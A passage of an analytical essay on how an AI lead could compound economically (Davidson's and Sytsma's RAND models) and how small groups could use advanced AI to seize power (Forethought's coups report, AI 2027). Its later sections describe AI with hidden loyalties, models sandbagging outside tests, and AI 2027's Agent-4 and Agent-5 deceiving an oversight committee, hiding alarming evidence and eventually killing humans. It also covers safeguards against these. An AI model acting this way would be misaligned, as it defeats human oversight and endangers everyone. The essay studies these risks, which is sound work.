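Davidson later decided that he had started timing the company's growth too early. The company's rivals become a serious threat when their AI is about as good as the company's, which might not happen until the software intelligence explosion has ended. His argument therefore depends on how fast capital can double at that point. The company would then have much stronger AI than it had at AGI and would have had more time to experiment with robots, so a one-month doubling time is more plausible. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, he suggested a more realistic case, with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and doubling times that start at about a month and then shorten. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every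 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though with less confidence than before.

Kokotajlo was more willing to believe that a company could succeed. It could sell medicines, software and games to the rest of the world and spend the income on raw materials and labour for its own robot economy, while keeping the robots to itself. Once that economy was large enough, the company would no longer need customers. One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to restrain many competing firms.

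The company would still need permission to build. Its factories would have to be in some country, whose government could tax, inspect or seize them, and officials would worry that they could be used to make weapons. Davidson expects the company to lobby hard and to make the government dependent on its services. Binder points out that if one country turned the robots away, its neighbours would grow rich from them, so a company facing strict rules could probably find another host. But moving would take time, and in Davidson's example the company has only nine months.

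## RAND's simulation: when an early lead compounds

Davidson's equation assumes that larger economies grow faster, so it shows the effects of a lasting lead but not how a temporary lead becomes lasting. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, modelled that earlier step in February 2026. In his model, a leading bloc of countries competes with a lagging one. Some forces widen the gap between them and others close it, and he works out which are stronger under different assumptions.

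Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through feedback between better AI, wider use of AI and more investment, when nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time. The definition does not depend on the size of the lead, so a bloc that is 10% richer than its rival may have a decisive advantage if its lead reinforces itself, but a bloc ten times as rich has none if the gap is closing. The term does not imply that the leader has military superiority or wants to dominate anyone, and he allows that the conditions behind the advantage can change.

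In about half of the 4,000 simulated competitions, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a lead in AI helps the leader extend it. In the runs without that assumption, the leader got that far ahead in only about one in 18.

### Three gaps

The technology gap, Δx, measures how much more productive the leader's AI and methods are. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and the energy to run them. These gaps affect the income gap, Δy, which compares output per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 five times and 4.6 a hundred times.

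Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the lead fades, positive if it feeds on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
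| λz | Rate at which a lead in deployment fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which a lead in hardware fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly extra income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

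The most important of these is λx, which combines two opposing forces: followers copying the leader, and the leader's AI helping to build better AI. λx is negative when copying is the stronger force. If the leader's AI improves faster than followers can copy it, λx is positive and the lead grows by itself, which is how the model represents a software intelligence explosion.

The head start represents advantages from outside the model, such as better laboratories or lighter regulation. It lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology is about 65% better than the follower's after a year, before counting any feedback.

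These gaps affect income sooner if investors respond quickly. In that case, the income gap Δy equals Δx + Δz. If investors respond slowly, Δy starts at 70% of that sum, and the rest follows over years as the leader builds up its capital.

### The deployment flywheel

If the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and leads in technology and deployment both fade when left alone, the two blocs converge unless technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough.

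To see how strong that is, hold the technology gap at 1. It pushes the deployment gap up by ρ a year. The deployment gap stops growing when its own fading cancels this push, which happens when it reaches ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size pushes the technology gap up by β times as much, while fading pulls the technology gap down by the size of λx. The lead therefore compounds if

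βρ > λxλz

Both numbers on the right are negative, so their product is positive. Sytsma reaches the same inequality by writing the first two equations as a matrix and finding when its determinant is negative.

He calls this loop the deployment flywheel. A bloc that uses AI widely collects data and experience, which improve its AI, and better AI finds more uses. The lead can compound this way even though the follower keeps copying and no AI system improves itself. If λx is positive, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality always holds, so a self-reinforcing lead in technology is enough to make the blocs diverge.

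### The hardware-reinvestment loop

In the model, hardware becomes scarce when the leader's deployment advantage exceeds its hardware advantage. The leader then wants to use more AI than its chips can run. Unused AI produces no income or experience, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation and in the income gap.

With quick investors, Δy is now Δx + Δh, and the hardware gap changes each year by μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh. If the technology gap is again held at 1, the hardware gap settles at μ divided by the size of λh + μ. Multiplying by β gives the push back on technology, and the lead compounds if

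βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A chip shortage slows the leader down, but the leader earns more and can spend more on chips. If it reinvests enough, the shortage protects its lead, because the follower cannot afford to build hardware at the same pace.

If a pair of blocs is unstable, slow investors delay their divergence but don't prevent it. The capital gap moves 7% to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year, so it takes longer to build up.

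### Four cases by hand

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of parameter values, each representing a view of how AI might develop. Putting each set into the two inequalities shows why the outcomes differ.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Converges |
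| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Converges only if hardware is scarce |
| Deployment flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Diverges |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Diverges |

In the flywheel case, the blocs diverge even though leads in technology, deployment and hardware all fade by 20% a year and AI is no more productive than a human worker. They diverge because the link between use and improvement is very strong, with β and ρ both set to 0.9. Nobody has measured either number, so the case shows that a flywheel could produce dominance but doesn't show that such a flywheel is likely.

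The stable gap is closer to the point where a lead compounds, and only scarce hardware keeps it from doing so. Even then, the gap closes very slowly, halving about every 32 years once the early movements have died down. If the leader reinvested slightly more, with μ at 0.065 instead of 0.05, the lead would compound despite the shortage.

### 4,000 simulated competitions

Because many of the values are unknown, Sytsma drew each one at random, independently and evenly across its range. He ran 500 competitions for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. He counts a leader as extremely dominant if its income is at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. With that gap, a leader spending a tenth of its output on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year.

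| Head start | Converging: fast / slow investment | Hundredfold gap: fast / slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes the share of runs that converge. Any change in that share is due to chance, because neither inequality includes the length of the head start and the simulation draws the other values independently of it.

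The remaining runs, about 28% of the total, diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average about 30% higher than the follower's. These runs meet the mathematical test for a decisive economic advantage, but a follower might hardly notice the gap, and a change in technology or policy could easily end the divergence before the gap became large.

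A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. Of these, 1,942, or 96%, had self-reinforcing AI progress. Hardware reinvestment drove another 80, and the deployment flywheel drove only two. Flywheel-driven runs are rare because deployment soon outgrows the available chips, and the hardware loop then takes over.

The two main mechanisms work at different speeds. In Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years. In most of these runs, governments would have time to react, but little time to debate whether there was a problem.

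### The assumption that produces most of the dominance

The simulation draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs a technological lead compounds by assumption. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5.5%) did, and more than half converged.

The shares depend on how often the simulation assumes a self-reinforcing lead, so they are not probabilities. Readers can substitute their own estimate of how likely such a lead is. Someone who puts it at 20%, and accepts the simulation's other assumptions, should expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time.

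The argument for a range that reaches 0.50 is weak. Sytsma bases the lower end on research into how quickly knowledge loses its value, but the upper end has no precedent. He starts from the estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make this growth four times as fast, which would add 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the resulting lead remains after copying, which gives about 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the upper end would be about 0.2, and the lead would be self-reinforcing in about 40% of the runs.

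The calculation also does not quite match the equation. It gives the amount added to the technology gap each year, but the equation multiplies the existing gap by λx. The two agree only when Δx is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as its rival's. At larger gaps, the equation makes the lead grow faster than the calculation supports.

Sytsma checked several other assumptions. Lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the share of runs that end in dominance by less than one percentage point. Counting a 50-fold gap as extreme adds about one point, and a wider range of depreciation rates makes no material difference. He reports no check on the range of λx, which affects the results far more than any of these assumptions.

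The 82 runs still support his more modest claim that dominance doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since they show that reinvestment can be enough, at least in the model. But they are a small minority even of the runs where AI progress does not reinforce itself, so the simulation gives more support than its headline figure suggests to the view that an ordinary technological lead fades.

### What a follower can do, and when

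Sytsma also tested two policies a follower might adopt. Both begin when the leader is five times as rich as the follower and continue until year 20.

Full-stack denial is meant to slow the leader's research and expansion together, through controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers. This makes it harder for the leader to turn better AI into wider use.

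| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, self-reinforcing progress | Hundredfold gap averted, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases with self-reinforcing progress. When it fails, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years. It works much better against the other mechanisms, though the right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

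Much of this difference comes from how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a self-reinforcing lead into a fading one only where λx was below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would work far more often. Nobody knows whether such a policy exists, but it wouldn't have to slow the leader. The equations describe only the gap, so a follower that learned to copy faster would lower λx just as a slower leader would.

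Sytsma finds that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, which he presents as a warning, not as advice. When progress is self-reinforcing, strong denial averts about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early enough, but this share falls quickly as the gap grows. This is partly because the ratio between the two incomes is squared each time the logarithm of a compounding gap doubles, so a fivefold gap becomes 25-fold and then 625-fold. A follower that acts at a twofold gap has 2.7 such doublings left before the ratio reaches a hundred, compared with 1.5 for one that waits for a fivefold gap.

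He goes further in his summary, writing that early, weak action beats late, strong action for every mechanism and both policies. The results for the hardware loop fit that claim less well. Strong denial that began at a fivefold gap still averted 93% of these cases, and starting somewhat earlier made little difference. A follower facing only the hardware loop could probably wait for better evidence, if it could still act strongly later.

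A follower might not be able to deny chips to the leader, because it would have to control something the leader needs. In 2026, the main controls have the leader restricting the follower, with the United States limiting what China can buy. Companies such as ASML may have more power than the follower to deny the leader chips, but the model doesn't include third parties, so it cannot show whom they would support.

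### Limits to compounding

In the model, a lead fades at the same percentage rate whether it is small or enormous. Real followers may catch up faster when they are far behind, because they have more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if they did, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would eventually stop growing, though at a very large size. This could still be bad for the follower, but it would leave more room for recovery than there is in the linear model.

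The value of better AI may also level off. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls a measure of AI performance "meek" if outspending other developers gives only a temporary advantage on it. If performance has a ceiling, cheaper hardware and better algorithms eventually bring developers with fixed budgets close to it too. An AI that already reads nearly every medical scan correctly cannot gain much from a hundred times the computing power. If performance has no ceiling and further gains stay valuable, a developer that can keep increasing its spending can stay ahead. Sytsma's technology gap combines both kinds of performance in one number, which makes lasting divergence easier to produce in the simulation.

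The follower can never overtake the leader either. If all the gaps start at zero or above, the three equations keep them there. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a more flexible model, in which the follower starts six months behind and advances both by copying and through its own research. If it passes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and advances through its own research alone. Britain lost its industrial lead in much this way, which Sytsma's equations could not reproduce.

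### AI that can replace every worker

The model assumes that AI can take over any human task, so a leader can keep adding AI workers without running short of people. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption using the elasticity of substitution, a standard measure that here describes how easily AI can replace people.

With an elasticity of 2, a bloc gains more from a given percentage increase in AI when it already uses more AI. If AI provides a tenth as much labour as people do, 10% more AI adds about 2.4% to total effective labour. If AI provides a hundred times as much, the same increase adds about 9%. The feedback through deployment is therefore weak at first and later approaches the strength that the main model assumes. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution affects when a bloc could become dominant more than whether it could.

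That conclusion holds only for elasticities above 1. Below 1, some human work remains essential and becomes a bottleneck, so extra AI adds less and less. Jones raised this objection to very fast growth. If he is right, the deployment gap could keep widening while the income gap stopped growing, and the leader would have less extra income to reinvest in hardware.

The assumption that AI can do all work also affects who benefits, because people would then receive income only from property they own or from transfers. A bloc could gain a decisive economic advantage while most of its citizens gained nothing. The model would not show this, because it measures income per person but does not measure how income is divided within a bloc.

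### War and disaster

Sytsma leaves out war, alliances and the possibility that AI escapes human control. He says clearly that a hundredfold income gap is not the same as military dominance, but he doesn't discuss how a bloc facing such a gap would behave before it opened. A follower with nuclear weapons might turn to military threats instead of adjusting its purchasing rules.

Believing the model's more pessimistic results could itself be dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage poses serious security risks for the United States. Like Sytsma, they work at RAND. They recommend making the US AI industry more resilient to deter conflict over AI without slowing American progress. Their warning makes acting while the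 gap is small look less safe, because several governments could do so at once, each against a lead that would have faded anyway.

Two other models include a risk of catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), every competitor's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, so a company that speeds up endangers its rivals and itself. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader and the follower each face a risk that depends partly on how much they know about safety. Sytsma's blocs face no such risk and have no reason to slow down. Adding one would end some of the simulated competitions early, with no winner, and give both sides something to bargain over.

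*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a delay between building a system and deploying it, and the system produces profit and risk only after that delay. This seems too optimistic for the case that matters most to Sytsma's result, because a self-reinforcing lead would begin with a company using its best AI internally to do research.

### Measuring which regime applies

The size of an early lead is a poor guide to whether it will compound, because the gaps in Sytsma's four cases follow the same path during the head start and diverge only afterwards. He therefore recommends measuring the feedbacks: how fast deployment is growing, how much income from AI goes into hardware, and how much AI improves through use.

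The first question is whether a technological lead grows faster when it is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Raschka's figures for open-weight models on the day of their release show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. We would expect such figures if λx were near zero or negative, but only if progress itself is steady.

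The evidence on that point conflicts. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR later found that Anthropic's internal models were improving at about twice their previous pace, which suggests that the steady trend may be ending. Estimating λx would require comparing such internal measurements across leading and trailing companies, including Chinese ones, and nobody has them.

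The strength of the flywheel, β, would be easier to measure. A company could train two otherwise identical models, one with data from its customers and one without, and compare them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes a first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can outdo open-weight models, possibly by training directly on user feedback. If that happens, wide deployment will help a leader improve its models as well as bring in revenue.

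The evidence that hardware protects a lead is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States against $9.3 billion in China. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, which counts against the idea of a hardware barrier. Sytsma answers that a follower can match the leader's models through greater efficiency and still lack the chips to run them across its economy.

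Moonshot's experience in July 2026 supports him in part. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. But Moonshot also planned to publish the weights within days, so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines. A follower can therefore spread its technology without owning the chips, though it may give up some of the income and user data that would drive its own flywheel. The equations include neither a follower's hardware shortage nor this way around it, because they limit only the leader's advantage in deployment.

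American companies are spending within the range that Sytsma considered. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion, or about 0.7% of world output, while Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to 0.3% to 10%. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered late, which suggests that spending is sometimes limited by equipment rather than money.

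A hardware lead would show that the reinvestment loop is running if it widened in step with the income already earned from AI, while rivals with comparable models could not raise the money to keep up. High spending alone would not show this, because companies could be paying for data centres with profits from older businesses or with borrowed money, in the hope of AI income that never arrives.

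## A small group inside the leading project: the AI-enabled coups report and AI 2027

Davidson's and Sytsma's calculations treat a country or a bloc as a single actor, but in practice a lead belongs to the people who can give the AI orders, who may be very few. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The most likely culprits are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officers. Such AI doesn't exist yet. It would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers and labourers.

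A coup in the country that leads in AI would matter more than one elsewhere, because whoever seized the state would also gain its AI lead over the rest of the world.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn others. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI that could do the work of all these people would remove their check on a leader's power.

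A plot that needs fewer helpers is less likely to be exposed, even if each person is just as likely to talk. If everyone who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one person does is about 98% with 200 people and about 10% with five. These figures are only an illustration, because real conspirators influence one another.

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no numerical estimate. The argument doesn't depend on developers learning to align AI, because a usurper could seize power with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and then lose power to them.

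### Three ways to do without supporters

The first risk factor is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because stricter ethical limits would slow their work. An army that fears war might rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. Leaders have real authority, so they have a respectable reason to ask for obedience. It is also hard to write a better rule, because officials disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and an AI system that has to act must side with one of them.

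The second is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while serving someone else. Researchers have trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. So far such deception is crude and easy to detect, and building a hidden loyalty into a major product would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. But an executive whose AI did all the research might not need human help to do it. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty to the next, and an army could end up buying a system that someone had corrupted long before military inspectors saw it.

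The third is exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Rising costs, faster research or a government merger could leave only one or two leading projects. Access within a project could narrow further for good reasons, since fewer employees should be able to use more dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. Human researchers also no longer need access once AI does the research.

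Each of these makes the others easier. For example, obedient AI inside a company could plant hidden loyalties in later systems, and a secretly loyal system could give its master excellent help and everyone else slightly worse help.

### When each one matters

The three risk factors depend on the deployment window in different ways.

| Risk factor | What it requires | When it is most dangerous | What changes when rivals catch up |
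|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | A large lead in useful skills | Early, while nobody else has comparable AI | Most of the advantage disappears |
| Hidden loyalty | Better AI than the inspectors have, then wide deployment | Someone plants it early and uses it later | Inspectors can search for it with equally good AI |
| Open loyalty to a leader | Wide use of AI in the army or civil service | Late, once institutions depend on AI | Very little, because a leader can buy from any supplier |

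The leads of 2026 lasted months, while armed forces usually take years to adopt new equipment. A hidden loyalty planted during such a lead would have to go undetected for years, even after inspectors had AI as good as the AI that planted it. This protection would disappear if the lead were long, or if a single supplier were the only organisation able to inspect its own work. Open loyalty doesn't require a lead, since a government with second-best AI could still automate its police. Rapid diffusion therefore protects a country better against the executives of an AI company than against its own head of state.

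### Three routes to power

The most familiar route is a military coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, so the danger could become serious before an army was fully automated. A plotter might gain control of the army's machines through a badly designed chain of command, a loyalty secretly built into them, or hacking. If one developer's AI had designed most of the machines, many of them might share the same flaws. Officers who all relied on the same AI adviser would also be vulnerable. Coups often succeed because everyone believes they have already succeeded, and whoever controlled the adviser could convince the officers of this.

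A company could instead build its own force. Raising a private army now takes so many people and so much time that the state would notice. Forethought suggests that a company with a near monopoly on AI could build factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business, and turn them to military use only when the government tried to break it up. This route doesn't require an existing army to automate first, so it depends most on the company's own lead. It also seems the hardest to carry out. Factories need land, electricity and suppliers, so officials would see them even if they misjudged their purpose, and the time needed to build them would give the government a chance to respond.

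On the third route, an elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power while working within the political system. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them all, and he might enforce minor laws only against opponents. AI officials would not leak or resign in protest, and a leader with exclusive access to a superhuman strategist could find every loophole in the constitution. In the extreme case, he dissolves the legislature and nobody can stop him.

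This third route looks the most plausible because the leader starts with lawful authority and needs neither robot soldiers nor a long technological lead. It is also the slowest, so courts and voters have more opportunities to resist if they recognise what is happening.

### Who controls OpenBrain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how control over a leading AI company might shift. The fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

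In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps a new model, Agent-2, for its own research in January 2027. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. China steals the model in February, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his technology industry advisers talk him out of it. By now the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little.

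In the AI 2027 scenario, a new security clearance requirement in May pushes out some of OpenBrain's foreigners, employees with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers, who might talk to the press. Their departure barely slows the company because AI is doing so much of the work. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain's employees understand its work roughly as well as a board of directors understands the daily work of a company's staff. Agent-4 also handles cybersecurity, so the company relies on it to guard the computers it runs on.

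Then safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The government also wants to replace the chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after employees protest.

In AI 2027, the committee can order OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, but its members have only weeks to decide, the evidence is inconclusive, and China is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that would let the work continue at almost full speed. The committee splits 6–4, and the scenario has two endings.

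### How the two endings distribute power

In the first ending, six members vote to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. The committee keeps its formal authority but uses it to grant the AI more and more freedom, so no executive or official gains the power that OpenBrain's lead seemed likely to give them. By the end of 2027 humans have lost their last realistic chance to regain control, and in 2030 the AI kills them.

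In the second ending, six members vote to slow down. The company shuts down Agent-4 and trains a model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so the President uses an emergency law to close the five next-best American projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The leaders of the closed companies get seats on an enlarged committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

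Some of these people think about seizing the AI for themselves, and they have excuses for doing so. An executive may think he has to act before the President makes the AI loyal to himself, while the President may tell himself that nobody voted for the executive. Some hold back out of conscience, and others because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Secret loyalties would also be hard to hide in a model whose reasoning others can read.

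The committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. It also lets every member read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help with a plot.

These rules protect the members from one another but do much less to protect the public. In May 2028 a superhuman model is released to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The committee gives both parties' presidential campaigns equal help, partly on principle and partly because members might otherwise expose it. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President refers vaguely to a group of experts. By 2030 many countries have joined a world government that carries the United Nations' name but answers to the United States.

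AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. A faction that objected to a seizure of power could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all the AI against the legislators. If the members agreed to keep control, they could probably keep it indefinitely. By 2030 they would most likely have settled among themselves whether to do so, even if no one outside knew.

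AI 2027 is a detailed guess and endorses neither of its endings. It is useful because it shows how measures that each seem reasonable can together concentrate power. For example, closing the rival projects gives OpenBrain time to make its AI safe, but it also removes the companies best able to resist the committee.

### Would anyone notice, or intervene?

One objection to these scenarios is that employees and rival companies would raise the alarm. In AI 2027, employees do so twice, first by leaking the memo and then by protecting the chief executive. OpenBrain's rivals also push for regulation, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. According to Forethought, these protections weaken as AI takes over the research, because a company without human researchers has few people who could leak. AI with a hidden loyalty might also deliberately perform badly when outsiders tested it. For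 now the objection is strong. AI did none of Anthropic's research with full autonomy in August 2026, so an executive with a secret project would still have to deceive many colleagues. Automation might increase the number of people involved for a while, if each researcher became productive enough to justify hiring more.

Governments can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Government intervention is a good defence against a company's executives, but not against a head of state who wants the AI for himself.

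An AI that reliably refused to take part in a power grab would restore the check that reluctant soldiers and officials have provided in the past. Such refusals may be the most valuable defence, but it is hard to decide what the AI should refuse. An executive with authority over a company's AI could tell it to make the next version secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal. If so, an AI that refused only to break the law would do it. The "helpful-only" versions that some researchers use would not refuse at all.

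Training AI to defer to a court or committee as a safeguard against coups could let that body carry one out. If a supreme court declared without any basis that it now governed the country, human soldiers would probably ignore it, but AI soldiers trained to accept whatever the court said would obey. Letting the AI interpret the rules itself avoids this, but a clever lawyer might then find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought recommends testing both the rules and the models on an enormous number of strange cases before relying on them.

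Leaders could also abuse the countermeasures. A president could appoint friends as inspectors, and a chief executive could use security rules to dismiss critics, much as OpenBrain's clearances remove possible whistleblowers. It helps to divide oversight among bodies with different interests, such as courts, outside auditors and legislators from every major party. But this is only a partial answer, because an elected leader who is dismantling checks will try to fill all of those bodies with allies over time.

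### Seizing an automated company from outside

Taking over an ordinary technology company against its staff's wishes achieves little, because the staff can leave. This is why employees' protests save OpenBrain's chief executive. If AI does nearly all the work, the new owner needs only the computers, the model and the authority to give it orders. A government might get these through an emergency law, and a criminal or foreign agency through blackmail or hacking. There are also fewer people to threaten or bribe when fewer people are in charge.

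An executive who replaces his staff with obedient AI therefore loses much of his own protection. The first person to control an automated company might not control it for long, so it isn't enough to ask whether its present leaders are trustworthy. Even a purely selfish executive has a reason to keep human employees who can refuse to obey someone who takes over from him.

Theft also becomes more rewarding when a model can do research, because the thief can put it to work as a researcher as well as sell or study it. In *AI 2027*, the stolen Agent-2 helps China stay within a few months of OpenBrain even though China has far fewer chips.

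### Safeguards and what they would prevent

Forethought proposes a set of rules, most of them aimed at a particular route to power.

| Rule | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| AI must obey the law | Every route that involves a crime |
| No single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup | A leader ordering the army's machines to seize power |
| AI must refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties or get around a developer's security | Secret control by an executive or another insider |
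| The army must use AI from several independent developers | One developer corrupting the whole force |
| Defenders must use the best hacking AI to secure vital systems before it spreads | A break-in that captures military machines |
| Governments must supervise weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to weapons | A private army |
| Developers must share AI that gives strategic advice as widely as is safe | One faction out-planning everyone else |
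| Government AI must not serve a party or an individual | An elected leader using the state against opponents |

A rule will not stop an executive who can quietly switch it off. Outside auditors would therefore need access to a model's training data and training code, since a model built to pass tests can look harmless. Different teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of them. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that others could check later whether anyone had altered the model. Finally, testers should try to defeat all these measures together.

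Most of these safeguards cost money or slow research, and a company in a close race will be tempted to skip them. A determined leader might also abolish them while taking power. They could still help, because many people who would never plan a coup might take an easy opportunity. The ambitious members of OpenBrain's committee behave this way, waiting to see what opportunities arise. Removing some safeguards also requires another party's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite its supplier's terms of service alone.

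Powerful people have a selfish reason to agree to such rules now, since none of them can be sure who will be able to seize power. That reason weakens as one company or official pulls ahead.

Sharing capabilities is the most awkward safeguard, because it could also help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought considers access by a single actor the worst arrangement and recommends giving dangerous capabilities to several trusted organisations that monitor one another. Project Glasswing met only part of this standard, because its members were asked to repair software but not to monitor Anthropic.

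For the same reason, Forethought advises against merging all AI development into one national project, unless this is needed to reduce other dangers. With several projects of similar ability, one company's AI can check another's. With only one project, outsiders lack the tools to inspect it, and any AI the project uses to inspect itself may share the hidden loyalty.

### Later dates and Plan A

In *AI 2027*, AI becomes better than any human at AI research in September 2027. The authors called their timetable roughly their median guess and thought progress could be up to five times slower or faster. In the introduction to an interview recorded in July, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give Kokotajlo's new median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028, a little over a year later than the scenario's date.

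That month his group, the AI Futures Project, also released *AI 2040*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at everything, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

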